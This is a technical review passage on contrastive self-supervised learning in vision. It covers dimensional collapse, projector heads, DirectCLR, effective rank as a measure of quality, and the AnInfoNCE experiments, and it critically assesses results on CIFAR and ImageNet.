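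The spectrum is plotted on a logarithmic scale, which cannot show an exact zero, so we can't tell from it whether augmentation noise removes all the variance from some dimensions or leaves a little. The linear theories disagree on this point. Jing and colleagues also did not vary the augmentation in this experiment, so the empty dimensions could come from strong augmentation, from the interaction between layers, or from both.

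Meta AI concludes that the system will represent limited information. Having fewer dimensions limits what a linear classifier can do, but 98 is still far more than it takes to represent a property such as rotation.

### Training without a projector

The backbone's 2,048-number output matters more in practice, because users keep it. Jing and colleagues found that its spectrum stays healthy if SimCLR trains with a projector. Without one, the loss acts directly on the backbone output, which then collapses along many dimensions. The accuracy of a linear probe on ImageNet falls as well:

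| Projector during training | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two layers, non-linear | 66.5% |
| None, with DirectCLR | 62.7% |
| One fixed low-rank matrix | 62.3% |
| One trainable matrix | 61.1% |
| One trainable diagonal matrix | 60.2% |
| One orthogonal matrix | 52.2% |
| None | 51.5% |

The orthogonal matrix can only rotate or reflect the vectors, so it leaves all the cosines in the loss unchanged. Training with it therefore optimises essentially the same loss as training without a projector, and the 0.7-point difference between their results roughly indicates how much results vary between runs. Given that variation, the gap between 62.3% and 62.7% means little, but the 15-point gap between no projector and a non-linear one is far too large to be chance.

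The accuracy gap doesn't prove that collapse lowers accuracy. Removing the projector changes the spectrum, but it also applies the contrastive loss directly to the backbone output, which trains the backbone to ignore whatever augmentation changes. Either effect could make object classes harder to recover from that output.

Manna and colleagues found the same sharp drop in the spectrum on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet100 when they trained SimCLR without a projector. The spectrum of the next-to-last group of layers hardly changed. Barlow Twins collapsed even more without a projector, although its loss explicitly penalises correlations between outputs.

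### DirectCLR

Jing and colleagues proposed DirectCLR to protect the backbone without a trainable projector. It takes the first $d_0$ of the 2,048 numbers in the backbone's output vector, rescales this subvector to length 1, and applies InfoNCE to it. The remaining numbers do not enter the loss, but users keep the full vector after training.

The idea behind DirectCLR comes from an analysis of linear networks. If neighbouring layers align during training, the backbone's last layer can learn any rotation a linear projector would provide, so a diagonal projector should be enough. If training also tends towards low-rank solutions, the projector can be low-rank from the start. DirectCLR is equivalent to using a fixed diagonal projector with $d_0$ ones followed by zeros on the diagonal.

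It might seem that the ignored numbers would learn nothing. They carry information because of the residual connection in the last block of the ResNet, which adds the block's input to its output. Leaving aside a final non-linearity,

$$r=h+F(h),$$

where $h$ is the input to the last block, $F$ is the block's trainable transformation and $r$ is the backbone output. Training then works as follows:

1. The loss sends a gradient only to the first $d_0$ entries of $r$.
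2. Those entries depend on all of $h$, because $F$ mixes its channels. The gradient therefore reaches every entry of $h$ and trains the earlier layers.
3. The residual connection copies all of $h$ into $r$, including the entries beyond $d_0$. These ignored entries therefore contain features that the earlier layers have learned.

The last weights in $F$ for the ignored entries receive no gradient from the loss, so they still have their random initial values at the end of training, as Manna and colleagues point out.

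Jing and colleagues confirmed that the ignored entries matter. A probe given only the first $d_0$ entries reached 47.9% accuracy, compared with 62.7% for the whole vector. When they instead applied the loss to a new random selection of $d_0$ entries at every step, accuracy fell to 43.0%. They conclude that the layers need a fixed selection to align. Another, simpler explanation is that the loss eventually acts on every entry when the selection keeps changing, so none is protected.

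The choice of $d_0$ is a compromise. If it is very small, the loss provides too little training signal, and if it reaches 2,048, DirectCLR becomes SimCLR without a projector.

DirectCLR's backbone spectrum resembles that of SimCLR with a projector. Its accuracy is slightly higher than SimCLR's with a trainable linear projector, but 3.8 points lower than SimCLR's with a non-linear one. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't fully explain why a non-linear projector prevents collapse. They add that DirectCLR still relies on a non-linear projector, because the last block of the backbone serves as one.

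Other experiments make DirectCLR's particular design look less important. *Understanding and Improving the Role of Projection Head in Self-Supervised Learning* (2022) found that DirectCLR performs about as well as SimCLR with a frozen random projector. A frozen projector taken from a trained SimCLR model did no better than a random one. All these fixed projectors did better than no projector, but worse than one trained together with the backbone.

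### Rank as a measure of quality

If collapse harms the vectors, a higher effective rank should indicate better ones, and computing the rank requires no labels. Garrido and colleagues justify using rank to measure quality with Cover's theorem, a 1965 result about linear classifiers. For points in general position, a linear classifier without an offset can produce every two-way labelling of up to $d$ points in $d$ dimensions, and half of all labellings of $2d$ points. More usable dimensions therefore make an arbitrary labelling easier to fit. But the theorem doesn't establish whether the extra dimensions help with the particular labels users want, such as object classes.

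In their experiments, Garrido and colleagues compared the effective rank of the projector output with the accuracy of the backbone output. They trained ResNet-50 models on ImageNet and varied settings such as the temperature, the weights of the loss terms, the learning rate and weight decay. Choosing settings by rank recovered most of the accuracy that they could get by choosing with ImageNet labels. The relationship also held for non-linear and nearest-neighbour classifiers. However, the best VICReg model for recognising cars did not have the highest rank, and some degenerate models with full rank performed badly. (VICReg, like Barlow Twins, spreads the vectors out without using negatives.)

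The listed settings do not include the augmentation, so the same properties vary between two views in all comparisons for a given method. These comparisons test how well a model uses its dimensions under that augmentation. They provide little evidence that rank can be used to detect a change in augmentation that replaces useful information with irrelevant information.

Researchers still use rank this way. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of models for microscope images of tissue, treats higher rank as a sign of richer information.

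Comparisons across many kinds of model are less encouraging. Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, tested 260 vision models, including models trained with labels. They computed effective rank from the backbone output, since public releases usually omit the projector. The table gives its rank correlation with the accuracy of a linear classifier, where 1 means that the two orderings agree perfectly, 0 means no relationship and −1 means that they are opposite:

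| Dataset | Effective rank | Effective rank divided by vector size | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.22 | −0.05 | −0.63 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.24 | −0.14 | −0.60 |
| Food-101 | 0.38 | −0.10 | −0.37 |
| Flowers-102 | 0.09 | −0.20 | −0.76 |
| Places-365 (scenes) | 0.46 | 0.01 | −0.18 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 0.42 | −0.55 | −0.21 |

Much of the weak positive relationship comes from the size of the vectors. Larger vectors can have a higher rank, and when Arputharaj and colleagues divided by the size, the relationship disappeared or reversed. *IdEst* (2026) reports that two models of different sizes from DINOv3, a family of large self-supervised vision models, have similar ImageNet accuracy but very different effective ranks. These results confirm Garrido and colleagues' warning against comparing different methods by rank, but they don't contradict the finding that rank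 helps to tune a single method.

Intrinsic dimension, in the last column, predicted accuracy more consistently. It is the number of values needed to describe a position within the cloud of vectors, estimated from the distances between each vector and its two nearest neighbours. A thread wound around a sphere has an intrinsic dimension of 1, although it extends in all three directions and has a full spectrum. Models with a lower intrinsic dimension tended to be more accurate, but it also depended on the architecture and the training method. It would not reliably reveal lost factors either, since an encoder can lower its intrinsic dimension by discarding them.

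Variance can also lie in directions that a task doesn't need. Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, focus on the variance within each class along the line joining two class averages. For classes $i$ and $j$, they define

$$\tilde V_{ij}=\frac{u_{ij}^{\top}\Sigma_i\,u_{ij}}{d_{ij}^2},$$

where $u_{ij}$ is the direction of that line, $\Sigma_i$ is the covariance within class $i$ and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the averages. A small value means that the classes barely overlap along the line.

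Suppose two equally common classes of mugs have averages 2 units apart. Within each class, the variance is 0.04 along the line joining the averages and 1 in each of 100 other directions. Then $\tilde V_{ij}=0.01$, and a classifier that uses the true averages makes almost no mistakes. The effective rank, computed from the covariance eigenvalues, is about 101. Deleting the other 100 directions reduces the effective rank to 1 without affecting this classifier. With few labelled examples, deleting them would help, because their variation makes the class averages harder to estimate.

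Luthra and colleagues found this pattern in several kinds of self-supervised training, including contrastive learning. Variance along the directions that separate classes shrank sharply, while the total variance within classes could remain large. They suggest that augmentation causes some of the remaining variance. A high rank can therefore come partly from variation that is irrelevant to recognising objects, though it might matter for another task.

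### Spectra that improve while information disappears

Some newer methods try to fill the space more evenly. Jeong, Kim and Hero (2025), in *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning*, introduced VSimCLR, which represents each image by a probability distribution. The encoder outputs an average $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for each of $d$ dimensions. Training draws a random vector from this distribution, rescales it to length 1 and applies InfoNCE, with an added penalty for each image:

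$$\frac{1}{2d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2-1-\ln\sigma_i^2\right).$$

The penalty pulls the vectors towards an even spread over the sphere. Jeong and colleagues report less dimensional collapse than with SimCLR, and accuracy at least as high as that of the methods they extend. They tested on five image datasets, all much smaller than ImageNet.

Noise can make the spectrum fuller here, because the penalty reaches zero when every image has $\mu_i=0$ and $\sigma_i=1$ in every dimension. The random vectors would then fill the space perfectly but contain no information about the images. InfoNCE works against that outcome, but individual dimensions could still contain mostly noise. The spectrum of the averages $\mu$ is therefore more informative than that of the random vectors.

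Rank can also mislead within a single training run. Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, used LeJEPA to train small encoders on synthetic images with three known factors. Two factors described the shape of a pattern, and the third described its energy, which mainly controls brightness. LeJEPA pulls two views together and pushes the distribution of outputs towards a standard Gaussian, without negatives. Both views had the same three factors and differed only in random graininess.

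In nine of ten runs with the default settings, the encoder first learned the factors and then abruptly lost some of that information, as measured by the average $R^2$ of linear readouts. Meanwhile, the loss kept falling and the effective rank rose. The checkpoint with the highest effective rank had an $R^2$ a median of 0.21 below that of the best checkpoint, the same median gap as for the last checkpoint. Performance also dropped with non-linear readouts, although Kakati notes that another readout might still recover the information.

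The encoders lost nearly the same combination of the three factors each time and kept the other combinations readable. Augmentation had not changed any of the factors, so the loss cannot be explained by unevenness in the usual sense, where some factors vary more than others. When Kakati let the shape differ partly between the two views, the decline disappeared. This resembles the result of Zaliaduonis and colleagues that keeping a factor exactly fixed can prevent InfoNCE from recovering all factors, but the losses differ. The cause of the decline remains unknown.

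A similar mismatch occurs in language models. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) reports that training on duplicated data raised RankMe, the effective rank computed from the vectors' singular values, by 96 to 109, compared with about 2 in healthy training. The formula also mattered. For one healthy model with 1,024-dimensional vectors, RankMe was about 120, while the version based on covariance eigenvalues was 1.06. Because its minimum is 1, that version could barely fall if the model collapsed.

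It remains unclear whether contrastive encoders can lose factors while their rank rises during training. Kakati tried SimCLR's loss on the same synthetic images, but the encoder never left its initial state, even with different learning rates.

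## Weak and strong augmentation on CIFAR: why the projector loses more than the backbone

The ImageNet spectra and readouts compared a network's layers under one fixed augmentation recipe. In *Toward a Geometrical Understanding of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning*, Cosentino, Sengupta and colleagues varied augmentation strength on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. As augmentation became stronger, the projector's weights lost rank, while the backbone stayed close to full rank and classified better.

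Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) report in *Guillotine Regularization* that removing the projector after training can add more than 30 percentage points to ImageNet accuracy. Researchers who have tried to explain this gain agree that the projector discards information about what augmentation changes, but they disagree about how it does so and how much of that information the backbone also loses.

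### Three augmentation strengths

Cosentino and colleagues trained SimCLR with a ResNet-18 backbone, which outputs 512 numbers, and a linear projector that maps them to 128. They used three settings:

| Setting | Area kept by the crop | Change in brightness, contrast and saturation | Hue shift, as a share of the colour circle | Random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 90–100% | Up to 4% | Up to 1% | No |
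| Moderate | 50–100% | Up to 20% | Up to 5% | Yes |
| Large | 8–100% | Up to 40% | Up to 10% | Yes |

All three settings also turn views grey as often as the standard recipe does, so the small setting is much weaker than the others in cropping but closer to them in colour.

The projector's rank was measured as the number of singular values of its weight matrix above a threshold. This number hardly changed during training with small augmentations. It fell substantially with large ones, which also gave the best backbone accuracy. A similar count for the backbone's output stayed at about 512, or full rank, throughout training, though this doesn't prove that the backbone kept every factor.

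The three settings differ in crops, colour changes and flips at once, so the experiment tests overall strength, not unevenness. In Ziyin and colleagues' linear model with fixed-length outputs, noise that affects all directions equally causes no collapse. If that model applies here, the large setting must also be more uneven in the backbone's feature space, which Cosentino and colleagues did not measure.

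### The projector's null space

Their explanation starts from an upper bound on the loss. Let $h$ and $h^+$ be the backbone vectors of two views, $W$ the projector's matrix, and $h^\star$ the negative that is most similar to $h$ after projection. A sum of $M$ exponentials is at most $M$ times its largest term, so

$$\mathcal L\le-\frac1\tau\,\mathbb E\big[\cos(Wh,Wh^+)\big]+\frac1\tau\,\mathbb E\big[\cos(Wh,Wh^\star)\big]+\ln M.$$

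This version of InfoNCE leaves the positive out of the denominator. The first term, which Cosentino and colleagues call the invariance term, pulls positives together. The second pushes each sample away from its nearest negative.

The invariance term ignores the length of the projected vectors because it uses their cosine. It therefore reaches its minimum exactly when $h^+-ch$ lies in the projector's null space for some positive number $c$. The null space contains all vectors that $W$ maps to zero. If the change due to augmentation, $v=h^+-h$, lies in this space, then $c=1$ satisfies the condition and $Wh^+=Wh$. Cosentino and colleagues state that this is the only way to reach the minimum, but they overlook pairs whose projected vectors differ only in length.

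Suppose the backbone represents shape and hue with one number each, and colour jitter turns $(1,\,0.5)$ into $(1,\,-0.5)$. The cosine between these vectors is 0.6. Without any change to the backbone, the projector can raise it to 0.88 by halving the second number, or to 1 by deleting that number.

A matrix that maps 512 numbers to 128 has a null space of at least 384 dimensions. The projector could therefore be fully invariant, mapping every change $v$ to zero, and still have rank 128, unless the changes from all images together span more than 384 dimensions. A handful of augmentations can produce changes that span that many, because the same crop may move the vectors of different images in different directions.

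Stronger augmentation also tends to add directions of variation. Cosentino and colleagues rotated an image with a single bright pixel 500 times and found that the covariance matrix had a higher rank when the range of angles was wider. The projector keeps more of its rank when the backbone confines the changes from augmentation to a few dimensions.

If the changes fill all 512 dimensions, complete invariance would require $W=0$, and the negatives could not be separated. The projector can therefore be only partly invariant. By the linear theory, it should give more weight to directions in which different images vary a lot compared with two views of one image. Ziyin and colleagues derived this rule for fixed-length outputs, and here it is applied to the backbone's features instead of the raw input.

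The push term may explain why the backbone improves. Under weak augmentation, two views of an image start out almost identical, so training mainly pushes each image away from its nearest neighbours, whatever they show. Under strong augmentation, the encoder has to use properties that survive large changes, and images of the same kind of object often share these properties. Cosentino and colleagues measured how often the nearest negative had the same class label as the positive. This proportion rose during training and was higher with stronger augmentation. It levelled off after a couple of hundred epochs in the small setting, but was still rising after 500 in the large one.

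### Nonlinear projectors

A linear projector has the same null space for every image, which is a severe restriction if augmentation moves the backbone vectors along curves. Suppose rotating an image moves its backbone vector around a circle whose radius $r$ describes the object's shape:

$$z=(r\cos\theta,\ r\sin\theta).$$

A small rotation moves a vector at angle $\theta$ along the tangent $(-\sin\theta,\cos\theta)$, and over the whole circle these tangents span both dimensions. A linear projector that removed movement along all of them would have to delete both dimensions, losing the shape as well as the angle. A nonlinear projector can output $r=\sqrt{z_1^2+z_2^2}$ and lose only the angle.

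Cosentino and colleagues extend their account to projectors with ReLU units. Such a projector divides the backbone's output space into regions and applies a different linear map in each, so each region can have its own null space. Deeper and wider projectors have more regions and can approximate a curve more closely.

Chaudhry (2026), in *The Geometry of Projection Heads*, describes the same idea for smooth projectors. Let $J$ be the projector's Jacobian, the matrix of its derivatives at a point. A small change $v$ in the backbone vector changes the projector's output by $Jv$, so its squared length after projection is

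$$|Jv|^2=v^\top J^\top J\,v.$$

If the projector's output stays the same under every small augmentation, then $Jv=0$ for every direction $v$ in which augmentation moves the backbone vector. In the circle example, $J=(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$, and its product with the tangent is zero at every angle.

Chaudhry then measures the loss using Fisher information, which describes how precisely one could estimate a small change in an augmentation parameter from a noisy vector. With noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in each dimension, the Fisher information about the angle is $r^2/\sigma^2$ in the backbone and zero after the projector. Chaudhry's theorem generalises this to several augmentation parameters, where each independent direction that the projector flattens reduces the rank of the Fisher information matrix by one.

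The theorem follows almost directly from its premise, since an output that doesn't change with a parameter contains no information about it. The theorem also assumes that the backbone still responds to augmentation. Chaudhry justifies this assumption by the backbone's random initial weights and large capacity, but neither ensures that the backbone will still respond after training. The theorem therefore explains what information a perfectly invariant projector loses, but doesn't prove that the backbone keeps that information.

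### Measuring rotations before and after the projector

Chaudhry trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs, with crops, flips, rotations and colour jitter as augmentations. The backbone was again a ResNet-18 with 512 outputs, but the projector had 2,048. Chaudhry then took 15 images from five classes and rotated each to 12 angles around the full circle.

The rotated copies of one image had an average squared distance from their centre of 0.0225 in the backbone and 0.0010 after the projector, which Chaudhry reports as a 21.85-fold reduction. The projector had four times as many outputs as the backbone, so a shortage of dimensions can't explain the compression.

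Most of this reduction is uniform shrinkage, which by itself loses no information. The distance between two rotated copies fell by a factor of 4.76, and the distance between class averages fell by a factor of 3.89. Shrinking everything by a factor of 3.89 would reduce squared distances by a factor of 15, which leaves a factor of only about 1.4 specific to rotation. The ratio of the distance between classes to the distance between copies rose from 2.04 to 2.50, but its standard deviations across the images were 0.52 and 0.72.

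Chaudhry also trained probes to predict an image's rotation angle. Each cell below gives the accuracy in the backbone, followed by the accuracy after the projector:

| Backbone and dataset | Reduction in spread | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 21.85 times | 52.27% → 37.55% | 55.46% → 43.56% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Not reported | 42.01% → 31.19% | 44.53% → 34.16% |
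| Small vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 4,015 times | 40.75% → 34.92% | 44.22% → 40.87% |

On CIFAR-10, the nonlinear probe's advantage over the linear one grew from 3.19 points in the ResNet's backbone to 6.01 after its projector. Chaudhry concludes that the projector entangles some of the information so that a linear probe can't use it, rather than simply erasing it. This entanglement accounts for a small part of the loss. Between the backbone and the projector's output, the linear probe lost 14.72 points and the nonlinear probe lost 11.90, about a fifth less. On CIFAR-100, the nonlinear probe lost only 4% less than the linear one.

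The probe scores are lower limits on what the projector retains, because the information the probes missed may be gone or just harder to find. Chaudhry trained the probes for only five epochs, and the nonlinear one had just two layers. Unless the probes rescaled their inputs, the projector's smaller variations would also have taken longer to learn from.

Compression is a poor measure of information loss, as the transformer results show. The transformer's projector compressed the rotations about 180 times more than the ResNet's did, yet the probes lost far less accuracy. Class distances shrank by a factor of 56, so here too most of the compression was general. The transformer backbone spread augmented views only about half as widely as the ResNet did, which does not fit Chaudhry's explanation that the compression was so extreme because transformer backbones leave these views widely dispersed.

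### Features weighted layer by layer

*Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning* (Xue, Gan and colleagues, 2024) explains the difference between the layers without relying on exact invariance. In its model, each input feature is either $+\phi_i$ or $-\phi_i$. Augmentation randomises the feature's sign with probability $\alpha_i$, then adds noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The backbone and the projector are each a single linear layer, with the same number of outputs, and training minimises a contrastive loss that is easier to analyse than InfoNCE.

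Xue and colleagues build on a known result about linear networks: if the two layers start out balanced, gradient flow keeps them balanced, so both layers have the same singular values. Each layer then multiplies feature $i$ by

$$\gamma_i=\sqrt{\frac{(1-\alpha_i)\,\phi_i}{\phi_i^2+\sigma^2}},$$

provided the feature is among those that the network has room to keep. The backbone applies this factor once, and the full encoder applies it twice.

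Suppose shape and hue both have strength 1, there is almost no noise, and augmentation never changes shape but randomises hue with probability 0.9. Relative to shape, hue has a weight of about 0.32 in the backbone and 0.1 after the projector, so its variance falls from 10% of shape's to 1%. Both layers contain the same features, and the projector only makes their weights more unequal.

If augmentation randomises hue every time, $\gamma_i=0$ and a linear network loses it from both layers. A nonlinear backbone can still keep it. Xue and colleagues prove this for a network whose units output zero until their input exceeds a threshold:

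1. The loss reduces the response to hue, since hue never helps to match two views.
2. At some point the signal entering the projector's hue unit falls below the threshold, and the unit's output becomes zero.
3. The loss then has no gradient with respect to hue, so the backbone's response stops shrinking before it reaches zero.

The proof requires starting weights in a suitable range and training without weight decay, which would continue to shrink the backbone's response after the gradient disappeared. Xue and colleagues argue that the usual weight decay is too weak to matter. With a decay of $10^{-6}$ and 100 epochs, they estimate a shrinkage of about 0.01%. Their estimate counts one step per epoch, but training on ImageNet in batches of 4,096 takes about 31,000 steps in 100 epochs. Before allowing for the learning rate, the same formula then gives about 3%, which is still small.

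One experiment tested the theory by blending handwritten digits into CIFAR-10 photographs and training a ResNet-18 on them with SimCLR. One view in each positive pair kept its digit, and the other lost it with a chosen probability. A linear classifier was then used to recognise ordinary handwritten digits from either the backbone's or the projector's output vectors. The more often augmentation removed the digit, the further the backbone outperformed the projector. When augmentation always removed the digit, increasing the weight decay reduced the backbone's advantage and eventually reversed it, as the theory predicts.

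Xue and colleagues also replaced the projector with a fixed rule that divides the second backbone output by a constant $\kappa$, the third by $\kappa^2$, and so on. Digit accuracy in the backbone was 97.3% with either the fixed rule or a trained projector, and 77.0% with neither, so unequal weighting alone can provide the projector's full benefit in this task. It provided only part of the benefit when they trained a contrastive network on 20 broad CIFAR-100 categories and tested it on the 100 finer ones. Accuracy was 21.8% without a projector, 30.2% with the fixed rule and 36.0% with a trained projector.

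### The projector as an information bottleneck

An information bottleneck compresses an input while keeping what is relevant to some target. In *Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck*, Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025) derive upper and lower bounds on how well the backbone can perform on later tasks. They conclude that a good projector should filter out information irrelevant to the contrastive objective. They add penalties and structural limits to control how much information the projector shares with the backbone, and report consistent improvements across datasets and contrastive methods.

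This account specifies what the projector should discard, but not how. "Irrelevant to the contrastive objective" also covers more than the factors that augmentation changes. It could include object rotation, which von Kügelgen and colleagues' encoder lost even when it was the same in both views.

Manna and colleagues tested whether a bottleneck could replace the projector. They trained SimCLR without a projector and fixed some of the backbone's 512 outputs at zero, which forces the vectors into fewer dimensions. On CIFAR-100, nearest-neighbour accuracy was 49.4% with 200 outputs left free and 52.5% with 480. Ordinary training gave 52.8% without a projector and 56.3% with one. They conclude that the projector must do more than act as a bottleneck.

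However, the test doesn't rule out Ouyang and colleagues' account. They place the bottleneck after the backbone, so the backbone's output can stay rich. The test fixes backbone outputs at zero, which puts the bottleneck in the vector that the classifier uses.

The projector can also make some information easier to read. In *Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics*, Aubret, Triesch and Teulière (2026) examined how networks represent objects that often appear together, such as forks and food. They estimate that when crops can be as small as 8% of the image, up to about 15% of positive pairs show different kinds of object. Training pulls such pairs together, which should give a fork and a plate of food similar vectors.

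Aubret and colleagues cut single objects out of their surroundings and tested whether each object's vector was closest to that of another object from the same setting, such as a kitchen. There were ten settings, so guessing would score 10%. For a ResNet-50 trained with MoCo v3, another contrastive method, the score was 39.2% in the backbone, 47.7% after the projector's first linear layer and 25.5% after its last. The projector computes its output from the backbone's vector, so it can't add information about the image. The score evidently rose because the first layer brought related objects closer together, and the last layer undid this. We can therefore infer little about the layers in between from a low score for one factor at the end of the projector.

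### Regularising only the last layer

Manna and colleagues traced the drop in rank to the layer that feeds the loss function. The same drop occurs inside a projector, so when there is no projector, the backbone's last layer partly takes over its role. They prove that if the input to a linear layer varies in every direction, the output can have zero variance in a direction only if the layer's weights cancel in that direction. When the input already varies little in some directions, the output can also have low variance in some directions even if the weights don't cancel.

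To keep the weights from cancelling, they added a penalty to the loss,

$$\mathcal L_{\text{total}}=\mathcal L_{\text{InfoNCE}}+0.1\,\|WW^\top-I\|^2,$$

where $W$ is the weight matrix of the last layer only. The penalty is smallest when the rows of $W$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, so that no output direction vanishes. An earlier method, WeRank, applies such a penalty to every layer.

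| Penalty | CIFAR-10, no projector | CIFAR-100, no projector | ImageNet100, no projector | CIFAR-10, projector | CIFAR-100, projector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 52.8% | 45.8% | 86.1% | 56.3% |
| Last layer | 85.1% | 53.1% | 46.8% | 86.3% | 57.5% |
| Every layer (WeRank) | 84.9% | 52.6% | 44.7% | 86.5% | 56.8% |

The penalty on the last layer helped in every column, and usually more than WeRank. Without a projector, the penalty gained 0.3 points on CIFAR-100, compared with 3.5 from adding a projector. Preventing the weights from collapsing therefore accounts for little of the projector's benefit on that dataset. On CIFAR-10, the penalty gained 0.6 points, compared with 1.6 from the projector, although differences this small could partly be chance.

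A projector forced to keep its rank can still discard what augmentation changes if its last layer has fewer outputs than inputs. Such a layer can have perpendicular rows and still have a large null space.

### Where the explanations differ

The explanations make different predictions about features that augmentation doesn't change. If the projector discards only the directions in which augmentation moves the vectors, these features should survive. In Xue and colleagues' formula, $\gamma_i$ also becomes small when a feature is very weak or very strong, even if augmentation affects all features equally. They tested this by keeping the digit in both views and changing only how strongly it stood out from the photograph. As the digit became stronger, digit accuracy after the projector first rose and then fell, while accuracy in the backbone barely changed. A null space made up of augmentation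 directions can't explain this pattern, so weighting seems to be a separate cause of information loss.

They also differ on whether a projector's low rank spreads back to the backbone. Chaudhry proves that, with a linear projector and weight decay, the backbone's rank eventually falls to at most the projector's number of outputs. The loss doesn't depend on backbone directions in the projector's null space, so nothing counteracts the decay there. For the network of Cosentino and colleagues, this would mean a backbone rank of at most 128, but they measured about 512.

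The two results are compatible if training ended long before the limit, which is plausible because the weight decay was only $10^{-6}$. Chaudhry's proof also assumes that weight decay can shrink the unused directions independently, but in a real network the weights that produce those directions usually also help produce the ones the loss uses.

Another disagreement concerns how much the projector needs to adapt. The success of Xue and colleagues' fixed rule suggests that unequal weights can be enough, while the geometric account favours deep nonlinear projectors. Chaudhry compared projectors of different depths on CIFAR-10:

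| Projector | Linear probe, backbone | Linear probe, projector | Reduction in spread along rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear layer | 68.1% | 64.2% | 49.1 times |
| Two layers | 73.4% | 56.5% | 57.2 times |
| Three layers | 75.2% | 51.1% | 78.5 times |

Deeper projectors had worse outputs but better backbones, which supports the idea that a flexible projector can take on more of the invariance itself. The result is also consistent with the layer-weighting theory, since each additional layer makes the weights more unequal and leaves the backbone further from the loss. The reduction in spread also varies a good deal between set-ups. For the two-layer projector, it was 57.2 here and 21.85 in the main experiment on the same dataset.

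### How much the backbone loses

The backbone must contain at least as much information about the image as the projector, because the projector's only input is the backbone's output. Testing whether the projector also protects information in the backbone requires comparing backbones trained with and without one. The digit experiment made this comparison, and the rise from 77.0% to 97.3% with a projector shows that it can preserve information in the backbone that direct training would make much harder to extract.

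Claiming that the backbone is protected from all loss would require more evidence. Chaudhry's backbone scores for rotation come from networks trained with rotated views, so they don't show how well the same backbone would have recognised rotations without that augmentation. We also can't tell from a high rank whether the backbone lost information.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues' experiment with rendered objects is a more direct test, because it measured the same factor in the same layer under different augmentations. Adding colour distortion to small crops removed background hue almost completely from the output. The preceding layer lost less, but its score for hue still fell from nearly 1 to 0.58.

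## An attempt to recover the lost factors, and its cost in accuracy

On synthetic data, AnInfoNCE, the loss that learns a weight for each output, recovered the style factors that InfoNCE loses. Rusak and colleagues then trained it on photographs with SimCLR's standard augmentations. The resulting vectors retained more information about the properties that augmentation changes, but a linear probe recognised objects less accurately from them. Rusak and colleagues blame the augmentations, which do not change the latent factors as the theorem assumes. This mismatch explains the incomplete recovery but only part of the drop in accuracy.

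### Results on photographs

Rusak and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100. Their compute budget lists one training run per loss on each dataset. They measured recovery by augmentation readout, testing for five colour changes one at a time, and guessing gives 50%. The table shows accuracies for the backbone output, in per cent:

| Dataset and loss | Object class | Greyscale | Brightness | Contrast | Hue | Saturation | Average readout |
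|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, InfoNCE | 90.9 | 56.1 | 59.3 | 62.6 | 55.4 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
| CIFAR-10, AnInfoNCE | 88.4 | 80.1 | 93.4 | 91.1 | 65.5 | 72.3 | 80.5 |
| CIFAR-10, AnInfoNCE without normalisation | 83.2 | 96.2 | 98.0 | 96.6 | 76.8 | 88.4 | 91.2 |
| ImageNet, InfoNCE | 68.2 | 98.7 | 71.6 | 72.5 | 68.0 | 61.2 | 74.4 |
| ImageNet, AnInfoNCE | 59.0 | 98.8 | 81.5 | 82.3 | 71.6 | 62.5 | 79.3 |

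On CIFAR-10, AnInfoNCE raised average readout by 22.8 points and lowered class accuracy by 2.5 points. The tradeoff was much worse on ImageNet, where average readout rose by 4.9 points and class accuracy fell by 9.2. Brightness and contrast accounted for four fifths of the ImageNet gain. Greyscale readout was already close to 100% under InfoNCE, and saturation readout barely improved.

The third row comes from a version that lets the output vectors have any length. This version had the highest readout and the lowest class accuracy on CIFAR-10. The recovery theorem does not cover it, since its proof assumes outputs of length 1.

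The theorem also concerns the output of the projector, where the loss acts, rather than that of the backbone. After the projector, average readout on CIFAR-10 was 51.8% with InfoNCE, 69.0% with AnInfoNCE and 74.6% with AnInfoNCE without normalisation. In all three sets of scores, the values for greyscale and brightness are identical, which may be a copying error. On ImageNet, switching from InfoNCE to AnInfoNCE raised average readout after the projector only from 53.0% to 57.1%, while class accuracy fell from 57.7% to 26.7%. Greyscale readout reached 71.0%, but every other readout score on ImageNet stayed below 56%.

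Extra information about brightness should not by itself lower a linear probe's accuracy, because the probe can give the unwanted directions a weight of zero. The fall in accuracy therefore suggests that the class became harder to read from the vectors.

### Changing only how the views are made

Moving from synthetic data to ImageNet changes several things at once. The encoder becomes a ResNet instead of a small fully connected network, its output has far more dimensions, and the views come from image augmentations instead of controlled changes to the factors. To separate these differences, Rusak and colleagues went back to MNIST's handwritten digits and changed only the source of the views, keeping the encoder and training procedure fixed.

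When the views came from the variational autoencoder's decoder, with factors changed according to a chosen $\Lambda$, AnInfoNCE had recovered all the factors with an $R^2$ of 1 and at no cost in accuracy. With SimCLR's augmentations, minus the colour changes that make no sense for grey digits, the cost appeared:

| Measure | InfoNCE | AnInfoNCE |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for the digit's class | 0.97 | 0.94 |
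| Linear $R^2$ for the factors | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Readout of cropping | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Readout of blur | 0.58 | 0.63 |

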